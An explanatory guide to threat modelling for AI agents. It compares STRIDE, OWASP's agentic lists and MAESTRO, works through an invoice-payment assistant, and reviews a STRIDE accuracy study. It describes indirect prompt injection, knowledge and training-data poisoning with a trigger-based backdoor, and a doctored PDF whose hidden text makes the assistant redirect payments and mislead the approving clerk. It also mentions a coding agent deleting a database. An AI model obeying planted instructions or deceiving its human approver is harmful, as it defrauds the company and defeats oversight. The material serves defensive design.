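# Threat models for AI systems: agents, retrieval, models, data pipelines and human approval

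## What a threat model is, and the five parts of an AI system it must cover

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do to a system, how they could do it, and what would stop them. Software teams usually write one early in a product's design, while the design is still easy to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines the work as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. In practice, people draw the system and use the drawing to discuss those concerns.

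For AI, the system to draw is mostly software built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in response to an input. On its own, the model can only answer, but companies now connect models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where a bad output can move money. For example, a company's assistant might read suppliers' emails, search an index of contracts, change suppliers' bank details and schedule payments. A clerk approves large payments and all changes to bank details. Once a month, the company trains the model further on past cases that staff have corrected. A threat model for this assistant has to cover five parts: the agent and its tools, the documents it retrieves, the model, the data pipeline that trains the model, and the people who approve what the agent proposes.

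### The four questions

Much threat modelling follows four questions, asked in order. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and then asks "What can go wrong?" Next it decides how to respond to each problem, and finally it checks how well it has done the work. The questions come from Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat models. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates the drafting to 2006–2014 and defends the phrasing almost word by word. He prefers "working on" to "building", for instance, because "building" invites a team to reopen everything it has already finished.

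The answer to the opening question is usually a diagram. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises drawing the system as it really runs, which is often messier than the design documents show. The diagram should show which outside data comes in, how the software assembles the model's input, which tools the model can call, where a person must approve something, and what enforces that requirement.

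Asking "What can go wrong?" produces the list of threats. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says a usable threat description includes who acts, what has to be true beforehand, what they do, and what happens to the assets and users. For example, "A former employee whose password still works copies the customer table, and the customers' addresses leak" includes all four and gives the team something to fix, while "Someone could hack the database" includes none of them.

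A team can respond to a threat in four ways: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Eliminating a threat often means dropping a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up form that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company must then protect even though nobody uses them again. Risk managers have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for AI systems at large scale, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. That frequency requires billions of interactions a day, so the argument applies much more to a global consumer product than to one company's invoice assistant. Microsoft also gives advice that applies more widely, which is to use impact to decide which threats get attention and likelihood to decide what kind of response to build.

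To judge whether the team did a good job, Shostack started with mechanical checks (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we file tickets and fix the problems). He later added outside signs, such as fewer or milder findings from incident reports and from penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls only for a "good enough" job, to encourage beginners, but Shostack, who co-wrote it, replies that it is hard to tell what would be good enough. The outside signs can also mislead, since reported incidents may drop because nobody was looking for them.

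### Assets, attackers and the diagram

An asset is anything of value in the system that needs protection. Microsoft's examples include money, passwords, customer trust, and machine learning models and their training data. The invoice assistant's obvious assets are the money and the supplier records, but the contracts and the model are assets too.

An attacker is whoever might go after them. By the OECD's summary, the US standards institute NIST describes attackers on AI systems by their goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of how the system learns. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, sorts them by position:

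- an outsider with no special access, who uses the system as any customer would;
- a malicious content provider, who controls a web page, document or data feed that the agent will take in;
- a supply-chain attacker, who tampers with a plugin, a software package or the model before the company installs it;
- an insider or developer with access to prompts, passwords or documents;
- someone who has taken over an outside service on which the agent relies, such as an email account.

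The content provider is the unusual one on this list for anyone used to ordinary software, because this person may never log in to the system or type anything into it. Instead, an unsuspecting user fetches the provider's content.

NIST's *attack surface* defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have some effect, or take data out. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees, such as the public internet and a company's private network. When a request crosses a trust boundary, the system often needs to check who sent it and whether they are allowed to make it, and may need to validate any incoming data before acting on it.

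A data-flow diagram shows all this on one page. These diagrams date from the 1970s, and trust boundaries came later (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*). A plain rectangle is an external entity, which is a person or program outside the team's control. A rounded rectangle is a process, parallel lines are a data store, arrows are flows of data, and a dashed outline is a trust boundary. Course notes from Edinburgh Napier University add a rule that every flow must go to or from a process. This is useful because a supplier never writes directly into a database. A program does it for them, and the team can put a check in that program.

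### STRIDE

Once they have a diagram, many teams look for threats using STRIDE, an acronym for six categories of threat. Shostack (2007) published the chart that Microsoft used to teach it. Microsoft had earlier asked developers to brainstorm, and Shostack reported, without giving figures, that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Ordinary example |
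|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A web site poses as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a program file on a disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone publishes a company's customer list |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone crashes a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A user with a limited account gains an administrator's powers |

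Repudiation, the least familiar of the six, means denying having done something when nobody can prove otherwise. Microsoft's example of a remedy is having a customer sign for a parcel on receiving it.

The team goes through the diagram element by element and asks which of the six STRIDE categories could apply. This helps novices most, because they have not met all the categories before. Microsoft warns that STRIDE can still miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice, says that methods like STRIDE grew out of traditional software flaws and need extending for AI. Layered frameworks such as MAESTRO try to do this.

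### The five parts

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Dehghantanha describes its work as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, which repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice. The agent software puts the company's standing instructions, the text of the email and a list of available tools into one input. The model returns a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a function. In this case, the function searches the contracts for the supplier's payment terms. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the result to the input. The model receives the longer input and returns another call, to schedule the payment for thirty days later. The code runs that too and adds the confirmation to the input. The loop ends when the model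 returns a closing message instead of a tool call.

In this loop, the model only emits text, and the code around it decides whether to act on that text. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output must be validated every time. Each result also becomes part of the next input, so a sentence from the email can still influence a tool call five steps later. Microsoft contrasts traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data, with a language model, which receives instructions and conversation in a single stream and may act on either.

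Retrieval supplies the model with documents it did not learn in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: searching a document store and adding the passages found to the model's input before it answers. Well before any question arrives, an indexing job splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. A separate embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that passages about similar things get similar vectors, and the job stores these in an index. When a query $q$ comes in, the software embeds it in the same way and looks for the chunks $d$ whose vectors lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two:

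$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The software then pastes the top few chunks into the model's input. The formula ranks chunks by how closely they resemble the question and does not account for who wrote them, when, whether they are true, or who is allowed to read them. Dehghantanha notes that a search without its own access checks can return documents the user has no right to see.

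The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. If an assistant seems to remember last week's invoice, that is because the surrounding software saved a note and fed it back to the model. Dehghantanha places the weights in the system's trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines everything else. The same survey calls the model's output untrusted. The two descriptions are compatible because "trusted" here means that the rest of the system depends on the component, and a system can depend on a language model even though the model is unreliable.

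The data pipeline is the process that turns examples into a model's weights. People or programs collect the examples, filter them, label or correct them, and run the training, and then someone releases the new version. Fine-tuning is a smaller version of this process that continues training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's own past cases. The pipeline runs more slowly than the agent, over weeks or months, and different staff often look after it. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has changed it, lets those staff trace an odd behaviour back to the examples behind it.

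The last part is the approval path, which runs from an agent's proposed action, through a person's decision, to the action's execution. Besides the person, it includes the code that decides which actions need approval, the screen that describes the action, and the code that carries it out. The person sees only the screen. If the rule "ask the clerk first" exists only in the model's instructions, an action can go ahead without approval whenever the model fails to comply. A payment system that rejects unapproved requests prevents this without relying on the model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* includes human approval points among the things a team must map, and counts the extra review work as a drawback.

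### Injection and the two kinds of poisoning

People often confuse three attacks, partly because in each one an attacker puts text somewhere. A coding assistant that can browse the web, search a company wiki and run commands is exposed to all three.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks the assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's description file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program. The agent software copies the file into the model's input, and the model issues the command.

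Knowledge poisoning means planting false content in a document store so that the search finds it and the model treats it as true. For example, someone could edit the wiki to give the wrong name for the company's approved software package. The page contains no instructions, only a false statement on a subject that developers will ask about. When a developer asks weeks later, the model may give them the wrong name.

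Training-data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add code samples in which an unusual comment always comes before an insecure function. A model that learns this pattern has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Here the trigger is the comment, and the model writes sound code without it.

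| | Indirect prompt injection | Knowledge poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The model's input in one run | The document store and its index | The training examples, and through them the weights |
| When | While the agent is working | Before the question, perhaps long before | Before or during training |
| How long the effect lasts | The session | As long as the entry stays in the index | As long as that version of the model is in use |
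| What removes it | Ending the session and deleting the content | Deleting the document and its index entries | Retraining on clean data, or returning to an earlier version |

The session and index entries in this table follow Dehghantanha's classification, and the training entries are based on how training works. A quick way to tell the attacks apart is to ask what would need to be cleaned up after each one. Deleting the bad code samples after training does not fix the model already in service, because training on them has already changed its weights.

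Real attacks can fit more than one of these categories. If a page in the document store contains instructions as well as falsehoods, it enters the system as knowledge poisoning but has the effect of an injection. An injection can also outlast its session if the agent has a memory. In an example from OWASP, an attacker uses an injected message to corrupt an office assistant's stored notes, so that the assistant leaks data each time the user returns. And if a company trains a model on its own past cases, the text of an incoming message can end up as a training example. The distinction is still useful, but one piece of text may need to be removed from two or three places.

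### The invoice assistant as a diagram

The invoice assistant has three external entities: the suppliers, the clerk and the bank. The clerk works for the company but counts as external because the software does not control what the clerk does.

Suppliers send emails and invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent software fetches each message and puts its text into the model's input, next to the company's standing instructions. When the model outputs a contract search request, the software queries the index and adds the retrieved passages to the input. The index has its own data pipeline, in which staff upload signed contracts and an indexing job splits and embeds them.

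The model then proposes an action. The software adds small payments directly to the payment schedule. It sends large payments and any change of bank details to an approval screen, where the clerk accepts or rejects them. If the clerk accepts, the software updates the schedule or the supplier's record. The bank pays on the due date to whatever account the record shows.

Every finished case goes into an archive, along with any corrections staff made. Once a month, a training job fine-tunes the model on the corrected cases and replaces the old version with the new one. The original model came from an outside developer.

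The dashed lines go in six places:

1. Between the mailbox and the model's input. Anyone who knows the address can write what arrives from the mailbox, while only the company writes the standing instructions.
2. Around the contract index. Staff choose which contracts to upload, but suppliers drafted some of the wording in them.
3. Between the model's output and the tools. One side is generated text, and the other is code that holds the passwords to the supplier records and the payment schedule.
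4. At the approval screen, which data crosses twice, once as a proposal on its way to the clerk and once as a decision on its way back. The clerk has an authority that the assistant lacks, and less information than the assistant had.
5. Between the archive and the training job. The archive keeps suppliers' words, the model's outputs and staff corrections side by side, and next month's model comes out of that mixture.
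6. Between the outside developer and the company, where the original model came in.

In the diagram, the email and the contract passages cross separate boundaries to reach the model, but they then sit in the same input as the company's instructions, with little more than formatting to keep them apart. Microsoft calls the assembly of that input a security boundary in its own right. It should have its own dashed line, although this is hard to draw because everything inside it is one block of text.

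How much a threat to such a system matters is mostly an empirical question, and the evidence is of very different kinds. Expert lists show what experienced people consider possible, but not how often it happens. Tests of threat-modelling methods can show whether people who use a method find more real threats than people who don't. Reasoning from the design shows what an attacker could reach if a given part failed, whichever model the company has installed, but not how likely that is. Controlled experiments do measure likelihood, usually as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. That rate applies only to the models and defences tested, and a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, one tuned to beat it. Studies of human approvers help show whether the clerk still catches bad requests by the two-hundredth of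 the day. Reports from systems in use prove that an attack has happened at least once, but they rarely include the number of failed attempts.

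## Threat lists and layered frameworks written by experts

After a team has diagrammed its system, it still has to identify the threats, and an engineer who has never heard of knowledge poisoning is unlikely to think of it during a meeting. Expert frameworks supply lists of threats. Some sort them by what an agent can do, others by technology layer or attack technique, and a few are methods for tracing an attack from one part of the system to the next.

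### OWASP's seventeen threats and its Top 10

OWASP's guide *Agentic AI*, at version 1.1 since December 2025, lists seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17. An engineer finds the relevant ones by answering six yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds a group of threats.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions |
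| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucination |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply-chain compromise |
| Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people in order to work properly? | T10 overwhelming the human reviewer, T15 manipulating the human |
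| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 poisoned messages between agents, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on groups of agents |

The invoice assistant is a single agent, so the answer to the last question is no. The answer to the memory question depends on whether the software saves notes between cases. If it doesn't, five of the seventeen threats don't apply, and the engineer has twelve left to consider.

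The guide's questions come with six playbooks of defences, each with measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The playbooks sometimes conflict. The playbook on tools calls for a user's explicit approval whenever an agent runs a financial function, while the playbook on human reviewers advises automating low-risk approvals and capping the number of requests. Every action the invoice assistant takes is financial, so the clerk would have to approve all of them under the first playbook but would be spared most of them under the second. The company has to choose a threshold for requiring approval, and the guide gives no numbers.

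The threats also overlap. OWASP lists goal manipulation (T6) and tool misuse (T2) separately, but it gives the same attack, in which an agent takes in hostile data and acts on it, as an example of both.

A bigger limit is that OWASP deliberately left out most threats that are not specific to agents. For details on retrieval and poisoned training data, it refers readers to its separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. A team that used only T1 to T17 would find little about the contract index and less about the monthly training job. Its references to that list also use the 2025 numbering. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026, in which "excessive agency" (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs) rose from sixth place to third.

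Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced OWASP's other, shorter list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, together with version 1.1 of the guide. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The Top 10 is useful for labelling findings so that other teams, auditors and vendors know what the findings refer to.

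### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published in February through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides a system into layers of technology. The right-hand column below applies these layers to the invoice assistant.

| Layer | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | The contract index, the archive |
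| 3. Agent frameworks | The loop that builds the input and runs tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and network |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring, the approval screen |
| 6. Security and compliance | Passwords, permissions, payment rules |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, the bank, the clerk |

The engineer assigns each component to a layer, goes through that layer's threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. The usual steps of rating, mitigating and monitoring follow. Huang lists fifty threats across the seven layers, thirteen of them in the agent ecosystem. Some of those, such as fake reviews in a marketplace for agents, are irrelevant to paying invoices, but the engineer has to read them to know that.

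The cross-layer step is more useful because it looks for attacks that span several layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the servers (layer 4), uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and thereby poisons the next update of the model (layer 1). Three different teams may look after those layers, and none of them would see the whole attack by checking only its own layer.

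*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* turns this into ten phases. Among other things, it adds an analysis of likely attackers, a map of trust boundaries, and a check of the source code to see whether each planned defence exists. Every threat rated high or critical should end up with at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. The team decides what to fix first by a formula:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{likelihood}\times\text{implementation gap}}{\text{implementation cost}}$$

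The team rates likelihood here by its own judgement, on a scale from "unlikely" to "very likely". If it misjudges how often suppliers' mailboxes get hijacked, the ranking will look precise but contain the same mistake. The process document (version 1.0.0) follows OWASP's numbering only as far as T15, but its own checklists for the layers include supply-chain risk and protocols between agents.

### Two reference works: ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2

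MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a number, so two companies can check that they mean the same one. Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun map indirect prompt injection to AML.T0051.001 and poisoning a retrieval store to AML.T0070. They found no single ATLAS technique that matches malicious instructions spreading from agent to agent. MITRE revises the catalogue, so anyone who cites a technique number should also record the version.

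NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. OWASP's guide cites the 2023 edition, but NIST issued a revised one in March 2025. An engineer would use the taxonomy to look up terms such as "poisoning" or "evasion" (crafting an input that fools a trained model), rather than as a procedure to follow. It is more useful for the model and the training pipeline than for a payment screen.

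ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 both classify attacks. Neither breaks an engineer's own system into parts, so the engineer still needs a diagram of that system and a way to work through it.

### Following an attack through the system

Dehghantanha uses a causal threat graph to trace how an attack moves through the system. Each node is a stage of the system or a state it can be in. Each arrow means that one compromised node can affect the next, and is labelled with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs to work. Defences go on the arrows they would block. For the invoice assistant, one chain runs from the supplier's email to the model's input, then to a tool call, then to the payment schedule.

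The graph also yields a number. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, and $\text{dist}(u,\pi)$ the number of arrows on the shortest path between two nodes, then the privilege-escalation distance is

$$\text{PED}=\min_{u\in U,\ \pi\in\Pi}\text{dist}(u,\pi)$$

Small payments go straight to the schedule, so their chain has three arrows. A change of bank details goes through the approval screen and the clerk's decision before it reaches the supplier's record, so its chain has five. The minimum is three, and it would still be three without the clerk.

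Dehghantanha treats a higher distance as a sign of more barriers, which is only roughly right. Each arrow counts as one by default, so a clerk who approves everything adds as much distance as a program that blocks every unapproved change. A team could raise its score by inserting a component that only forwards messages. The drawing seems more useful than the number, mostly because drawing it makes people write down what each step of the attack requires.

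The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must remain secure for any of the defences to be of much use. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights, the standing instructions, the code that isolates and checks tool calls, the storage of passwords, and the indexing pipeline with its private document stores. For the invoice assistant, the list should arguably also include the archive, because the training job reads it and then rewrites the weights.

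Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, follows attacks through five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. The engineer picks an entry point and imagines a specific attack, such as instructions hidden in a PDF that the agent will summarise. At each zone, the engineer asks what could go wrong, which control would stop it, and what happens if that control fails.

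The engineer turns the riskiest stories into attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps needed to reach it below, joined by "and" or "or". The engineer labels each step with an ASI number, which leads to suggested defences, and then tries to defeat those defences on paper. Schneider also checks every type of session for what the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta, in which an agent can read private data, take in content from unvetted people, and send information out. The invoice assistant has the first two and would gain the third if somebody let it reply to suppliers.

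The zones describe the agent's own loop, so they leave out the clerk and the training job. Schneider compensates by using MAESTRO's seven layers as a final checklist.

### One doctored PDF

Suppose a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a PDF invoice. The page looks normal, but it contains instructions in white text on a white background for the assistant to replace the supplier's account number and describe the change to the clerk as a typo correction. The assistant proposes the change, the clerk approves it, and the next payment goes to the thief. Later somebody corrects the payment date on the same case, so the case joins the corrected cases used to train next month's model.

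| Step of the attack | STRIDE | OWASP's T1–T17 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the hidden text | No close match | T6 goal manipulation | Layer 1, prompt injection |
| The model calls the tool that changes bank details | Elevation of privilege | T2 tool misuse | Layer 3, tool misuse |
| The clerk approves a misdescribed change | No close match | T15 human manipulation | Layer 7, human trust |
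| The case becomes a training example | Tampering, loosely | Left to the separate language-model list | Layers 1 and 2, data poisoning |

The result of a STRIDE analysis depends heavily on how the engineer works. An engineer who checks one part at a time will pass the mailbox, because the message came from the supplier's real account, and the PDF, because it arrived exactly as its author wrote it. The payment code also passes, because it accepts calls only from the assistant, and the assistant made the call. Schneider checks an office assistant the same way against EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything, and finds that every part passes even though the data leaked.

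Tracing the PDF from end to end makes it clear that a person with no account on the payment system has changed a supplier's record. Security engineers have long called this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that the person lacks. STRIDE has the right category for that outcome, but none of its six categories would lead a beginner to suspect a sentence in an invoice.

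OWASP's list is the most specific about the fraud. In its example under T15, an attacker uses injected text to swap a vendor's bank details, and the user makes the transfer. But the list splits this one crime across three entries, T2, T6 and T15, and a team that assigns them to three people could end up with three partial fixes.

MAESTRO has a layer for every step, including the training example, but which layer a step belongs in is less settled. Huang originally put tool misuse and goal manipulation in layer 7, the agent ecosystem, while *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* puts them in layer 3, with the agent's software. Two careful teams could file the same PDF under different layers, so comparing their threat models layer by layer would be misleading.

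### Where the clerk fits

The frameworks differ most in how they treat the human approver. OWASP's guide distinguishes two ways to get past a reviewer. In T10, an attacker floods the reviewer with requests until they stop reading closely. The guide's example is a prompt injection in an expenses system that generates thousands of minor approval requests, with a large fraudulent one among them. In T15, the reviewer has plenty of time but believes a false account. The PDF is a T15 attack, so limiting the number of requests would not stop it.

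The Top 10 covers the human approver in ASI09, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as confident, polished explanations misleading people into approving harmful actions. This is close to T15. Their description doesn't mention flooding, so a company that works only from the Top 10 might prepare its clerk for misleading explanations but not for too many requests.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* covers the clerk in two separate layers. Layer 5 includes the approval screen, the reviewer's capacity and the logs, while layer 7 includes human users, their trust and outside services. This division makes some sense because software engineers build the screen and managers train the clerk, but the clerk's mistake with the PDF involves both layers, since a trusting person reads a misleading screen. One of the document's seven cross-layer patterns connects them by combining an overwhelmed reviewer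 with manipulated trust. A team that skips the cross-layer phase to save time would miss that connection.

### Does STRIDE need replacing?

The case for keeping STRIDE starts with treating the model as an untrusted component. An engineer who assumes that any text reaching the model might control its output doesn't need to predict how an attacker will word an injection. The engineer instead asks what the code behind the model will do with a hostile tool call, which is an ordinary question about permissions. A company can also use the same six categories for its website, payroll and agent, and its staff may already know them.

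Huang objects that STRIDE is too narrow to cover data poisoning, unpredictable decisions and groups of agents. On data poisoning, this looks overstated when somebody breaks into the archive and edits it, because that is plain tampering. The objection holds up better for the PDF attack, where nobody alters the archive and the software files the thief's words there as designed. Schneider makes the broader point that these attacks string together legitimate steps, but grants that STRIDE exposes them when the engineer applies it to the whole attack path. So the disagreement is more about whether a team examines each box on a diagram separately or traces attack paths across it than about the six categories. The misled clerk is an exception, because STRIDE has no good category for an honest person who makes an authorised decision on false information.

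Layered methods work best when a system has many parts and many owners. A checklist with separate layers for data and models makes the training job harder to forget. A team that thinks only about a single run of the agent can easily miss attacks that develop over months, like the poisoned model update. But working through fifty threats and ten phases takes a lot of time for a small company with one assistant, and people are tempted to fill in a long checklist without thinking about each threat.

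OWASP chose not to prescribe a particular method because "methodologies can impose cognitive barriers, deterring newcomers". An engineer with no training in threat modelling can answer six questions in an afternoon and identify a dozen relevant threats. The list also works with whatever method a company already uses. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the threat guide or build it into products. That shows the list is easy to adopt, but not that it helps teams find more real threats. A list also gives no instructions for discovering attacks that aren't on it. OWASP does recommend that teams adopt some method and mentions MAESTRO's extensions for agents, so a team can use the list and MAESTRO together.

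For a system the size of the invoice assistant, it seems sensible to trace each threat on OWASP's list along the diagram and apply STRIDE wherever the path crosses a trust boundary. A quick pass through MAESTRO's layers would then catch the archive and the training job. A bank with forty agents and a separate team for each layer has more reason to start with MAESTRO.

### How experts compiled the lists, and what they can't tell

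The agentic Top 10 is a consensus document. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Alan Turing Institute. MAESTRO began as a post by one author. Dehghantanha started from about a hundred papers and reports and read about forty in full. He graded each from A, for peer-reviewed work with formal proofs or published materials, to D, for industry reports.

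Many of the same people worked on several of these documents. Ken Huang, who proposed MAESTRO, was also a core contributor to OWASP's guide, and Apostol Vassilev, NIST's lead on adversarial AI, reviewed both the guide and the Top 10. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) says he co-leads OWASP's agentic work and is its representative in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. This overlap makes terms more consistent across the documents, but it also makes agreement between the frameworks weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

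Wide consultation helps make a list complete, because hundreds of practitioners looking for gaps probably won't miss a common type of attack. But it provides little evidence of how often each type happens. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but in the announcement they name an incident for only six of them, and ASI09 is not among the six.

Even counting the known incidents is hard, because the totals for each category depend on which OWASP document you use. OWASP released its guide and the announcement of the Top 10 together, but they classify some incidents differently. In one incident, an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into Amazon's Q coding assistant. The guide lists this under supply-chain compromise, while the announcement uses it to illustrate tool misuse. In another, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database. The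 guide lists this under supply-chain compromise too, but the announcement lists it under rogue agents.

OWASP has since tried to bring data into its separate list for language-model applications. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, says in OWASP (2026)'s announcement that the project tested its experts' judgement against these incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

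The count may be low because, as OWASP says, companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. It would also be low if few attackers tried, or if victims recorded a fraudulent payment and never found the hidden text behind it. Vulnerability databases also record flaws found in products, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. To calculate a rate, OWASP would need to know how many systems were exposed and how many attempts failed. The ranking is best read as advice on what to prepare for, still based mostly on the experts' judgement.

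The lists are also poor evidence that a defence works. OWASP has published a mapping between its agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a standard against which outside auditors certify AI agents. Schneider highlights the mapping's caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A company could meet every requirement listed for goal hijack and still have its agent hijacked into paying a thief.

One recommended defence might even help the attacker. OWASP's playbook suggests reducing reviewers' fatigue by having AI write clear, concise explanations of its decisions. In the PDF attack, the clerk approves the change because of such an explanation, which the thief dictated. Good summaries may still save the clerk from many honest errors, and whether they prevent more losses than they cause depends on how real reviewers behave with and without them.

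## Tests of threat-modelling methods and surveys of the people who use them

To test a threat-modelling method, researchers need a list of the threats a system really faces, so that they can check a team's findings against it. The check gives two scores. Precision is the share of the reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the real threats that the team reported:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

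Here $TP$ is the number of correct threats reported (true positives), $FP$ the number of incorrect ones (false positives), and $FN$ the number of real threats the team missed (false negatives). Suppose the invoice assistant faces ten real threats, and a team reports five threats, four of them real. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and its recall is 4/10, or 0.4. A manager reading the team's list would see mostly correct threats and could not tell that six others were missing.

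### STRIDE on a newspaper's publishing system

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured both scores for STRIDE. Their participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of about four analysed all or part of a system that newspapers use to publish digital editions. They had about 50 pages of documentation, some lectures, a four-hour lab session and roughly ten days to finish at home.

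The correct answers came from a catalogue of threats in a reference book on STRIDE, which the students also used. Two of the researchers decided which entries applied to the system, assuming it had no login checks, logs or encryption. They counted a reported threat as correct if it matched an entry, applied under those assumptions and had a realistic description. They counted an applicable entry as overlooked if a team gave no example of it. The two graded separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 reported threats.

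| | Correct | Incorrect | Overlooked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten teams | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Team with the highest recall | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Team with the lowest recall | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Half of the teams found a quarter of the threats or less, so most teams did worse than the average suggests. The students found an average of 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more.

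Errors varied across the six categories. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because their stories were too vague to check. For denial of service, they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. The students rated the method's steps as easy or of normal difficulty. The researchers had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed, and the final exams confirmed this.

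In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login checks and access rules. Their average precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, but only one expert graded their reports.

These scores don't show whether STRIDE helped, because no team worked without it. An observation from the third year hints that it did. Before using STRIDE, that year's teams assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted channels and sessions that expire. But by then they had also spent more time with the system, and Scandariato and colleagues call the observation preliminary.

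Experienced engineers might do better than students, but it isn't clear by how much. The students had little practice, but they had more training than most practitioners, who according to Microsoft get two hours at most. The catalogue is a bigger problem for AI work because it predates systems like the invoice assistant. If a real threat matched no entry, the graders would have marked it as incorrect, and they would not have penalised a team for missing it. The recall of 0.36 therefore applies to ordinary software threats, and a team's recall for instructions hidden in an invoice could be higher or lower.

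Counting overlooked threats takes a lot of work, and some researchers leave it out. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares two ways of applying STRIDE, one of which examines each diagram element separately, and reports precision but not recall. This doesn't settle whether to check boxes one at a time or follow attacks along a path, because that dispute is mostly about overlooked threats. An engineer who checks every box in the doctored-PDF case and finds no threat has missed the fraud, but this doesn't lower precision because the engineer has reported nothing false.

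### MAESTRO and OWASP's lists against STRIDE

No published study appears to have compared MAESTRO or OWASP's lists with STRIDE on an AI system in a controlled experiment. Such an experiment would randomly assign similar teams to different methods, give them the same system, and score them against a list of threats compiled independently of the methods.

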